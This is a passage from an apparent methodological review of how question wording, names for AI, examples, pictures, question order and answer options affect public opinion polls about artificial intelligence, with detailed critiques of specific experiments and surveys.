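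Second Raven also has an interest in the result, because it promotes AI-assisted interviews like its own as a remedy for misleading polls. That doesn't justify dismissing the numbers, but the study's design is a more serious problem. The firm did not randomly assign people to think about themselves or about society. Respondents gave their opinion of AI first and explained it afterwards, and someone who dislikes AI may mention job losses because they are a respectable reason for disliking it. Nearly all the effects on society that the firm lists are harms, so dividing people by whether they mentioned such effects may partly divide them by their attitude toward AI.

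Surveys that ask everyone about both society and themselves avoid this problem, and the gap in them is much smaller. In February 2026, 16% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive, and 40% said negative. For the impact on themselves, the figures were 23% and 31%, so the balance of opinion was 16 points better than for society. The gap in YouGov's March 2024 survey was 12 points, compared with 60 points between the two groups in Second Raven's interviews. The questions differ, but the comparison suggests that thinking about society lowers people's opinion of AI by much less than the interviews imply. Most of the 60-point gap may reflect which people chose to think about society.

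The evidence from first thoughts and metaphors also can't show whether what people picture causes their attitudes. A person may distrust AI because the Terminator comes to mind, or think of the Terminator because they distrust AI, and their survey answers would be the same either way. Zhang and Dafoe avoided this problem by assigning their terms at random, but their experiment measured which technologies people connected with a term, not how they felt about them. To test for a causal effect, researchers have to randomly vary what people picture and then ask about their attitudes.

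## Experiments that change the name, definition or example

Several research teams have randomly varied how they present AI and compared people's answers. Some changed a single word, while others added a definition, a picture or several pages of text. Many of these additions also argued for a view of AI. For example, "AI can spot cancer early and save lives" is both an example and an argument, so an experiment that adds it can't show which of the two changed people's answers.

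### Ten names without a description

The cleanest experiments change only the name. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two of them, run on an online work platform with mostly British participants. In the first, 397 people each answered questions about one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". They weren't told what the technology was for.

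The term used for a system accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar it seemed to people and 14% of the variation in how human-like it seemed. On a five-point scale, people rated AI as more human-like than a computer (2.39 versus 1.65). They rated AI and computers as about equally capable (4.01 and 4.23), and both as much more capable than a "sophisticated statistical model" (3.44).

The same people then judged whether the thing would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, and the name made no detectable difference. No term differed from "AI" by more than 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.27. Ratings varied far more by task, with a gap of 1.8 points between predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human made people treat every term as simply "not a human".

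### The same decision under six names

The second experiment reran a well-known study by Min Kyung Lee, who had found that people trusted an algorithm less than a human manager to evaluate employees, but about as much to assign work. In the new version, 622 people read one of Lee's short descriptions. In one, a customer service worker called Chris has his performance judged from recordings of his calls. In the other, Chris works in a factory and is told which machine part to check. The decision-maker was either a manager or a system with one of six names. These are the average levels of trust, from 1 to 7:

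| Decision-maker | Judging Chris's calls | Assigning Chris a machine part |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

For judging calls, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence". That gap, about one standard deviation, is large for a change of name. The true difference is probably smaller, because this is the largest of the fifteen gaps between the six names and each average comes from only 40 to 48 people.

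The system called a "sophisticated statistical model" was the most trusted for judging calls and the least trusted for assigning work, so a pollster can't correct for a name by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Langer and colleagues describe "algorithm", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model" as raising trust overall, but the regression figures they cite apply only to judging calls. For assigning work, two of those three names had slightly lower average trust than "artificial intelligence".

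Ratings of fairness also depended on the name, but ratings of procedural justice (whether the process was fair, consistent and open to appeal) did not. The researchers note that they measured trust and fairness with one question each and procedural justice with seven, so the effects of a name might cancel out across the seven. That would be a reason to use attitude scales with several questions. But some of the seven questions were about whether Chris could express his views or appeal, and there is little reason to expect the name to affect those answers.

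Langer and colleagues also warn that the choice of name can determine whether a study replicates. Lee had found no significant difference in trust between managers and algorithms for assigning work. Langer and colleagues found the same when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but trust was significantly lower than in a manager for the other four names, including Lee's own term, "algorithm". "Artificial intelligence" scored 0.44 points below the manager and "robot" 0.24 points below. Only the first gap is statistically significant, but the difference between the two gaps is well within chance, so this is weaker evidence for an effect of the name than it seems.

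In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud--Redon studied anxiety instead of trust. They collected words related to AI from 705 people, then tested how such words affected the anxiety of 552 others. The wording had an effect, and people viewed "computers" more positively than "robots" or "new technologies". Familiarity may partly explain this, since computers were by far the most familiar of Langer and colleagues' ten terms.

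### Adding AI to a question about trust

A question can also mention AI while asking about something else. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) asked Americans how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution to do what is best for society. They asked some respondents about "American hospitals", for example, and others about "American hospitals that use Artificial Intelligence systems". Each person answered one question, and each version had roughly 650 to 870 respondents between July 2020 and April 2021. The questions did not define AI, partly because the survey tool limited them to 175 characters.

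| Institution | Trust without AI (1 to 7) | Trust with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 | −0.80 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 | −0.42 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 | −0.36 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 | +0.20 |

All four changes were statistically significant. The rise for government agencies puzzled the researchers, who suggest that Americans may trust their government even less than they trust AI. If people average their trust in an institution with their trust in AI, and the latter is about 3.3, averaging would predict the direction of all four changes. But it doesn't explain why trust fell more than twice as much for police precincts as for hospitals.

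Some of the lost trust had nothing to do with AI. Trust in companies fell by 0.46 points when respondents were told that the companies used implicit bias training, slightly more than it fell for AI. Trust in police precincts fell by 0.51 points for bias training and 0.55 for "machine learning algorithms", the main technique behind modern AI. It fell by about 0.25 points more for "Artificial Intelligence" than for "machine learning algorithms".

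The added words may also change which institutions people think of. "American companies that use Artificial Intelligence systems" could suggest Google rather than a local builder, and "government agencies" that use AI could suggest NASA rather than the tax office. The experiment measures how much the phrase changes trust, but it can't separate people's opinion of AI from their opinion of the organisations they expect to use it.

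### "Super Intelligence"

At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. As Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order left the legal definition unchanged, so "Super Intelligence" includes machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations. A spam filter would seem to qualify, although the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

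The name change is a poor natural experiment, even though the technologies it covers stayed the same. Agencies have adopted the new name unevenly, and some federal web pages use both terms. California's governor has ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Comparing polls from before and after September would also mix the effect of the name with the effects of other AI developments that autumn.

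A split ballot would solve those problems, though it isn't obvious whether the name would make answers more positive or more negative. "Super" is a word of praise, but a machine that outthinks everyone is frightening. The name has also become political. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", so some respondents might react to him rather than to the technology. Researchers would need to analyze his supporters and opponents separately.

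### Five definitions, and no comparison group

The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to communicate, has tested definitions of AI as well as messages about it. In a pilot study, it recruited 250 people online and randomly showed each person one of five definitions. All five described AI as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data, and one added that AI lacks awareness or consciousness "like humans do". The methods supplement to *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the study.

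Participants rated nine statements about AI, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", before and after reading a definition. Their understanding improved by the researchers' standard, and 21% said it had changed. But no group answered twice without reading a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions a second time. Some may also have come from recall, because participants had just read one of the nine statements, "AI is designed to search for patterns in data".

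The FrameWorks Institute's first large survey experiment, with 1,557 people, did include a group that read nothing. According to the institute's main report, a definition alone didn't seem to be enough to make people understand that AI can be biased. This fits the pilot for the 2019 international survey, where a definition also made little difference. Neither result shows that definitions in general have little effect. The FrameWorks definitions were all dry, and none named a product. A definition that mentions robots could have a larger effect.

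### Spam filters and fraud alerts

The third FrameWorks survey, with 3,379 participants, came closer to testing examples. One of its fourteen messages gave the pattern-finding definition and then listed everyday uses of AI, including sorting spam, warning of possible bank fraud and recommending films. A second message added an explanation of how biased data lead to harmful results, and a third also mentioned ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. A comparison group read no message.

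FrameWorks Institute publishes graphs of the results that support its recommendations, and none of them includes the everyday examples. The most likely explanation is that the examples made little difference to the outcomes FrameWorks cared about, but the missing results don't show that they had no effect. With fifteen groups of about 225 people each, the margin of error on a difference between a message and no message is nearly 0.2 standard deviations, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

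Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. The message with everyday examples, such as a spam filter, also mentioned the police and the prediction of crime, and it ended by saying that we need to be sure AI "isn't used to cause harm". No group in that survey read the definition on its own, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the examples. It also measured beliefs about bias, support for regulation and similar outcomes rather than whether people thought AI was good or bad overall.

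The effects the institute does report are modest. Compared with the group that read nothing, two messages about the people who build and run AI lowered by 4% and 6% agreement that AI doesn't need humans. A message that compared AI to an amplifier lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by 4%. Fourteen messages and five groups of questions allow at least 70 comparisons, and three or four would pass the usual test of significance by chance.

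FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates, recommends examples quite unlike spam filters. They come from areas such as policing, housing and child welfare, and are meant to "show concrete harm". The evidence for using them comes from six focus groups with 36 people in total. This may be good advice for a campaign, but a pollster who put such examples into a definition of AI would be measuring opinion after respondents had heard only one side's case.

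### Alexa, friendly robots and the Terminator

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, varied pictures separately from arguments. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults from a probability panel. Everyone read the same definition, which said that AI is sometimes described as computers "being able to think for themselves". Random groups also saw one of four sets of pictures:

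- no pictures
- an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri
- two real household robots
- the Terminator with the logo of Skynet, and the Marvel villain Ultron

The researchers independently varied the text. Some people read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements and some read neither. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

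The pictures alone had no significant effect. The groups were large enough that the margin of error on a difference between two of them is about 0.12 points. If the Terminator picture had lowered average support by a quarter of a point, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

The statements had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful statement and 2.41 after the frightening one, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations by the researchers' calculation. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no statement, whose average was 2.50.

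The pictures did change the effect of the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the smart speaker and read the hopeful statement, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains and read the frightening one. Bingaman and colleagues think a matching text may have helped people decide what the picture implied about AI. However, the gap of 0.48 overstates the effect because these were the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each. The highest and lowest of that many groups would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if neither pictures nor text mattered.

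Several things could explain why the pictures had no effect on their own. Most people had probably seen the Terminator before and needed no reminder. The definition may have made everyone think of science fiction, including those who saw a smart speaker. Or assimilation in some people may have cancelled out contrast in others. The averages don't show which of these explanations is correct.

### AI that "thinks" and AI that "exhibits patterns"

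Critics often object to language that treats AI as a person, partly because they expect it to mislead the public about what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half of the readers on each topic got a version with human-like language, where they read, for example, that nobody understands how the models "think". The other half read instead that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

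The researchers compared changes in thirteen outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI and whether AI is good for society. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is little or no effect. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for twelve outcomes and was inconclusive for the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers.

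The other 97 participants read articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that reading could change people's views within one session. The evidence that views on AI's impact changed was overwhelming, but the same people answered similar questions before and after reading, and no comparison group read nothing, so some of the change could have come from answering twice. The articles apparently didn't change people's expectations about AI replacing human work.

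Hou and colleagues also collected data that could show how examples affect attitudes. They randomly assigned people to read about language models or recommendation systems, then asked both groups the same questions about AI. They tested whether human-like language had different effects for the two technologies, but not whether the technology people read about changed their opinion of AI. Since the data are published, anyone could run that comparison. It would need some care because the articles differed in more than their topic, and because failing a reading test excluded 38 of the 200 readers of one language-model version but only 9 of the 200 readers of one recommendation version.

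### Good and bad news

Texts that make an argument can change answers much more, at least when the questions are about the text's subject. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave each of 2,142 Americans a short text about how AI helps the environment, one about how AI harms it, or no text. Participants then rated the effect they expected AI to have, from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

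| Expected effect of AI on | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| The respondent's own life | +3.3 (not significant) | −5.7 |
| The respondent's own work | −2.3 (not significant) | −5.7 |

All these figures are differences from the group that read nothing. When the researchers left out their statistical controls, the drop for humanity was still significant, but the drops for people's own life and work were not. Roughly a third of the negative text's effect on views about the environment carried over to views about AI's effect on humanity.

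This spread of opinion from one aspect of AI to others could reflect a general attitude toward the technology, but it could also have happened because AI's electricity use is a reason to worry about humanity as well as the environment. A better test is whether a text affects opinions to which it is irrelevant. The positive text, about energy efficiency in buildings, made people 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot, also on a wide rating scale. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that consumers may group very different technologies together as "AI". But the same text had no significant effect on what people expected AI to do for humanity, their lives or their work.

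The two texts also used different examples: the positive one was about AI in buildings, and the negative one was about AI more generally. The negative text had a larger effect, which could be because it was bad news or because its subject was broader. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 1,491 members of an American probability panel read three short news items, about language, medicine and dating. One random group read about AI advances in each area, and the other read about scientific advances that didn't involve AI, so the groups' items differed in both the advance described and whether it involved AI. People trusted the AI advance less in all three areas, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating.

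The AI items and their counterparts described different advances, which weakens the researchers' claim that people trust AI less than other science. The AI item on dating was about romantic relationships with chatbots such as Replika, and its counterpart was about the brain chemistry of love. A participant could find the chatbot item sinister for reasons that have little to do with AI. Participants also rated each advance rather than AI as a whole, so the experiment can't show how an example affects general attitudes toward AI. To isolate the effect of the AI label, researchers would have to describe the same cancer test to everyone and tell only half of them that it uses AI.

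### How the effects compare

The experiments used different scales, so where possible the table also gives each difference as a percentage of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, for instance, a difference of 0.6 points is 10%.

| What the researchers changed | What people judged | Difference | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name: "statistical model" instead of "AI" (Langer and colleagues) | Trust in a system that judges an employee | +1.19 points (20%) | Nothing |
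| The same change of name | Trust in a system that assigns work | −0.34 points (6%) | Nothing |
| Name: nine other terms instead of "AI" (Langer and colleagues) | Ability at thirteen tasks compared with humans | None significant | Nothing |
| Name: "computers" instead of "robots" (Ragot and colleagues) | Perception and anxiety | More positive | Nothing |
| Added "that use Artificial Intelligence systems" (Collins and Jones) | Trust in institutions | −0.80 to +0.20 points (−13% to +3%) | Possibly which institutions people pictured |
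| Definition with everyday examples (FrameWorks Institute) | Beliefs about AI and support for regulation | None reported | A warning about harm |
| Pictures of assistants, robots or film villains (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI | None significant | Nothing |
| Hopeful instead of frightening statement (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI | +0.18 points (about 5%) | Argument only |
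| Human-like language (Hou and colleagues) | Thirteen views about AI | None clear | Almost nothing |
| Negative text about AI and the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 points (15%) | Example and argument together |
| The same text | AI's effect on humanity | −10.5 points (5%) | Example and argument together |
| AI advance instead of another advance (Nikolova and Angrisani) | Trust in that advance | −0.23 to −1.22 standard deviations | The whole invention |

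The biggest effects occur when people judge something specific that they know little about, such as an unseen system that grades Chris's phone calls. The name is then one of the few clues they have. Arguments also have large effects on answers to questions about the specific point argued.

Effects on opinions of AI as a whole are much smaller, at about 5% of the scale or less, even when the text predicts the end of humanity. This is limited evidence that people have a fairly stable general attitude, rather than building their answers from whatever they read last. It is limited because most of these experiments used only a sentence, a picture or a paragraph, and people may already have had stronger examples in mind.

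A small shift in average opinion can noticeably change the percentage reported in a newspaper headline. If opinion follows a bell curve and half of the public is favourable, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations, like the one between Bingaman and colleagues' two statements, raises the favourable share to 57%. This seven-point rise is larger than the usual margin of error for a poll of 1,000 people, but far too small to explain why Ipsos and Pew reported such different results in 2025.

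### Testing the example alone

Only one of these experiments, by Bingaman and colleagues, changed the example but not the wording and then asked about AI in general. It used pictures, two of its three sets showed robots of some kind, and it took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release. The experiments on names don't test the effect of examples, because "algorithm" and "statistical model" are labels. So there is very little direct evidence about how answers change when a pollster writes "AI, such as chatbots" instead of "AI, such as face recognition".

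A simple experiment could test how the example in a definition affects attitudes toward AI in general. Everyone would read the same plain definition of AI, followed by a randomly assigned example or no example at all. The examples would be spam filters, software that reads medical scans, police face recognition and autonomous weapons. Respondents would then immediately answer the question about AI in general. Using two mild and two alarming examples would help show whether any effect comes from alarming examples in general or only from weapons.

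The wording of the examples would have to avoid mentioning any benefit or danger, because a phrase like "weapons that could kill the wrong people" is an argument. Researchers could add such arguments for a random half of each group. If "such as autonomous weapons" lowers support by 2 points and the phrase about killing the wrong people lowers it by 6, the argument accounts for the other 4 points.

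A separate sample should first rate how good each example is and how typical it is of AI. At the end of the experiment, participants should say what they had been picturing. If most of those who read about spam filters still pictured a chatbot, a null result would mean that the example failed to replace the one they already had in mind, not that examples don't matter.

The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 15.7 / d² people in each. For a difference of 0.17, that is about 540 people per group. An example without an argument will probably have a weaker effect, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 8,000 for the five versions. Testing the extra phrases about benefits and dangers would require more. Pew's 2023 survey on AI had about 11,200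 respondents, so a major pollster could run the basic version by changing a few words in a questionnaire it already planned to send.

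## Question order and answer options

An earlier question can bring an example of AI to mind, just as a definition can. Someone who has just said whether the police should use face recognition will probably still be thinking of it when the pollster asks about AI in general. The general question may be neutral, so a reader who checks only its wording would find no problem. Fox News gives a margin of error of 3 points for its 2026 poll on AI regulation and warns that "question wording and order can influence results", but it doesn't estimate how much.

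### Marriage and life as a whole

The best-known experiment on this is about happiness. Norbert Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai asked Germans how satisfied they were with their marriage or relationship, and how satisfied they were with life as a whole. They published the results in 1991 as *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*. ("Part-whole" means that one question covers part of what the other covers.)

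| Order of the questions | Correlation between the answers | Variation shared |
|---|---|---|
| Life, then marriage | 0.32 | 10% |
| Marriage, then life | 0.67 | 45% |
| Marriage, then life, after an introduction announcing both | 0.18 | 3% |

People who had just thought about their marriage gave it a lot of weight when they judged their lives. Those who heard the introduction had thought about it just as recently, but they took the two questions as parts of one conversation and apparently left their marriage out of "life as a whole" to avoid repeating themselves.

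Averages can hide the effect of question order, because asking about marriage first can make happily married people more satisfied with life and unhappily married people less satisfied.

AI surveys often announce that the next few questions are about AI, much like the introduction in the third version. But they also tend to ask about many uses. When the researchers asked three specific questions first, the introduction no longer led people to leave those topics out of their general answer, presumably because they took the general question as a request to sum up. So people might take "AI overall" to mean "AI apart from police cameras" after one question about police cameras, but to include all the uses listed after questions about eight of them.

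The marriage result is well known, but the evidence for it is mixed. Many Labs 2 did not reproduce the stronger correlation, and Haberstroh and colleagues found opposite changes among German and Chinese students. However, *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* found in a telephone experiment with 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho that people answered differently about their state's economy after a similar question about the local economy.

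### Clinton and Gore

Questions can also affect each other when neither question's topic includes the other's. In 1997 the polling firm Gallup asked Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Vice President Al Gore was. It asked a random half about Gore first. *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (Moore, 2002) compares the results with those of a similar experiment on two leading Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole.

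| Honest and trustworthy | When asked about first | When asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| *Gap* | *18 points* | *3 points* |
| Gingrich | 41% | 33% |
| Dole | 60% | 64% |
| *Gap* | *19 points* | *31 points* |

When people rated one politician after the other, their ratings of Clinton and Gore became more alike (assimilation), while their ratings of Gingrich and Dole became less alike (contrast). The inclusion/exclusion model predicts contrast in both cases, because people can't treat one politician as part of another. People may have seen Clinton and Gore as a team because they were president and vice president, but that explanation is post hoc.

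When a survey asks about trust in two AI companies one after the other, the ratings might move closer together if respondents see the companies as part of a single industry, or further apart if they see one as careful and the other as careless.

### The order of recent questionnaires

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about AI in general before asking about most particular uses. It defined AI as technology that does human tasks "such as creating text, images, and making decisions", then asked how much people knew about AI, how excited and how concerned they were, and a few other general questions. Its seventh question was whether AI would do more good or more harm in daily life, and 55% expected more harm. The earlier question about concern could have influenced that result, but the questions about jobs and AI supervisors can't have, because they came later.

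Quinnipiac University (2026) numbers its poll questions in the order it asks them and publishes some in separate releases. The AI questions start at number 16, so readers of the AI release can't see which topics the first fifteen questions had brought to respondents' minds.

Question order could matter within the AI section too. Opinion on health care was almost even (43% expected more good, 45% more harm), but people had just judged education, where 27% expected more good and 64% more harm. If they compared health care with education, they may have rated health care more favorably than they otherwise would have.

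Judging by the item numbers in its summer 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center also seems to have asked about AI's impact on the country before its impact on jobs, privacy and children. Just before the question about the country, it asked people how often they had used AI in the past month, which probably made some of them think of a chatbot rather than a weapon.

CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to encourage the replacement of human workers. Two questions earlier, CBS News had asked about AI's effect on the number of jobs.

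YouGov's August 2025 survey opened with a question about what was most likely to cause human extinction. This could be another reason its result was less favourable than Ipsos's.

The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefs respondents before asking about AI policy. The briefing mentions AI programs that have broken regulations, given incorrect information or treated some groups unfairly. This is reasonable, because respondents need to know the problem to make sense of a proposed remedy, but the answers reflect the opinions of people who have just been reminded of AI's failures.

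Respondents to the questionnaire in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) first estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. They later respond to the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Someone who has chosen a high probability may feel obliged to agree.

### Experiments on order in AI surveys

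Very few researchers have tested whether question order or answer options change answers about AI. In one test, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal promoted either safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Each person saw the three topics in random order.

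People preferred safety to innovation by about 12 points, and this preference hardly depended on when a topic came up. Compared with the topic asked about first, it was 0.4 points weaker for the second and 1.5 points stronger for the third, and both differences could be due to chance. But the preference for governments over technology firms was 4.0 points stronger for the second topic and 2.9 points stronger for the third. The preference for international rules was stronger only for the third topic, by 2.8 points.

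Those shifts are large relative to the average preference for governments, which was only about 3 points. Together with that average, they imply a preference of about 0.7 points for the first topic, 4.7 for the second and 3.6 for the third. A survey that asked each person about only one topic might have found no preference for governments.

Earlier topics may have given people examples to draw on when answering about later ones. People clearly favoured governments in policing and warfare but not in the workplace, so thinking about weapons first might have changed how someone viewed workplace AI. Or people may have worked out their views as they answered. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, because it should weaken preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg tested the effect of each topic's position but not of which topic came before it, so their test can't separate these explanations.

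All participants said how risky AI was and whether it needed regulation before they saw any specific proposals. The experiment therefore also can't show whether answering specific questions first changes people's answers to general ones, which is the order effect that matters most for an ordinary poll.

Evidence from other subjects suggests question order often matters little. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) reports only small order effects in a Facebook survey. In about 10% of question pairs, one question affected answers to the next, and those effects depended on which pairs the researchers included. Schaeffer and Presser, in *The Science of Asking Questions*, suggest order may matter less when people see the questions than when they hear them. If so, telephone polls such as Quinnipiac's are more prone to order effects than online ones.

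### The middle answer

In June 2025, 50% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 10% said they were more excited than concerned, and 38% said they were equally concerned and excited. If Pew had offered no middle answer and the 38% had split evenly, the result would have been 69% concerned and 29% excited. If they had split in the same proportions as everyone else, it would have been 82% and 16%.

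Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more good or harm has no middle answer. In March 2026, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. To produce the same ratio in Pew's survey, about seven in ten of the people who chose the middle answer would have had to lean toward excitement. That seems like a lot, so differences in wording and timing probably matter too.

The middle group, who answered "equally" to Pew's question, also mixes people who are both thrilled and alarmed by AI with people who don't care much either way. When Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, 35% were excited and 80% concerned, so at least 15% were both. Pew's question has no "not sure" option and only 1% of people skipped it, so people without an opinion may have picked "equally" as the closest answer.

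Offering a middle answer can turn a majority into a plurality without changing the gap between the two sides. When Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the United States over ten years, 35% chose "equal", 39% expected a negative impact and 18% a positive one, a 21-point lead for negative answers. Quinnipiac's March poll also found a 21-point lead, but there a majority of Americans expected more harm than good. The two questions differ in other ways, so the exact match is partly luck.

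The number of options on each side may matter too. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In a Quinnipiac University Poll the same month, two of the four options for what AI companies should do meant less speed. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety and 47% wanted them to slow down, for a total of 77%. People who dislike extremes may have seen "slow down" as the moderate choice once "stop" was on the list.

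### "Don't know" and "never"

Far more people say they don't know when a pollster offers that answer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked respondents whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, and let them answer that they didn't know enough to say. 46% chose that answer. Quinnipiac did not offer that option on the previous question, about whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and 13% gave no opinion. The same people answered both questions, though the subjects differ.

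Leaving out people who answer "don't know" can make opinion look much firmer. When asked whether AI's leaders represented their interests, 47% said no and 5% said yes, a ratio of about nine to one among people with an opinion. But those who answered "don't know" tended to know less about AI. They included 69% of people who knew hardly anything about it and 27% of those who knew a great deal.

By contrast, CBS News reported only "yes" and "no" answers to its question about what AI companies are trying to encourage. The two shares add up to 100% for every item, so the results show no uncertainty, even about companies' motives.

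For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system with feelings and perceptions of its own would exist. One version of the question gave a date and asked for a probability, while the other gave a probability and asked for a year. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in the median forecast between the two versions.

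The public's raw answers differ, though. The median answer was a 60% chance by 2100 when the question fixed the date, but the median year for a 90% chance was 2075 when it fixed the probability. The fixed-probability question didn't let people answer "never", which the researchers acknowledge may have made forecasts earlier. When asked about "never" separately, the public gave it a median chance of 25%.

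Some simplifications of the answer options seem harmless. Quinnipiac asks whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI, "or not", without spelling out the opposing view. *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions* (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) reports two national experiments on other subjects, in which this shorter form produced answers similar to those from a form that stated both views in full.

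### Agreeing with statements

The habit of agreeing with statements can affect single poll questions as well as attitude scales. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a report that used only one of the statements would give a lopsided picture.

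Reversing some statements, as the ATTARI-12 does, reduces the effect of a habit of agreeing. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the score for slowing down AI combines two statements in favour with one against. The score for banning advanced AI combines three statements that all begin "I support". If a habit of agreeing raised every answer by half a point on the seven-point scale, the reversed statement would cancel one of the others, so the slowdown score would rise by about 0.17 points and the ban score by 0.5. Bans would then look more popular relative to a slowdown than they really are.

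### Lists of concerns

People who are given a list of risks may choose ones they might not have thought of themselves. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory that asked people to name, in their own words, three possible causes of human extinction by 2100. Only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. An open question like this measures unprompted worry better than a list that includes AI, though someone who forgets to mention AI may still consider it dangerous.

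The same difference appears with more ordinary worries. Pew asked people who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason, and 9% mentioned job loss. When Quinnipiac asked about jobs directly, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Only 2% of Pew's group mentioned the environment, while 48% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to affect it negatively. Both kinds of answer can be sincere, since a person may believe that AI uses too much electricity without worrying much about it.

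Answer lists can also leave out possible reasons for a view. Quinnipiac gave opponents of a local AI data centre three possible reasons, which didn't include dislike of AI itself. Of these opponents, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

### What randomising can do

Pollsters often randomise order to limit its effect on answers. For AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the pollsters shuffled a list of topics so that no item always came first, and reversed the answer options for half the sample.

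The order of answer options needs varying as much as the order of questions. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues report that people who hear the options read aloud can favour the last ones, especially people with less education. Quinnipiac's telephone question, as printed, ends with "more harm than good", the answer this effect could favour. On a screen, the first option may have the advantage. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, a lead of nearly 12 points over the second that wasn't due to its content. Each feature appeared equally often in both positions, so this didn't distort the average preference for safety or any other feature.

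Randomising question order averages the effects of context without removing them, because each person's answer still depends on the order they were given. In Moore's example, a fully randomised poll would report that 53.5% of Americans found Clinton honest and 64% found Gore honest. That gap of 10.5 points matches neither the 18-point gap when people judged each man first nor the 3-point gap when they judged him second.

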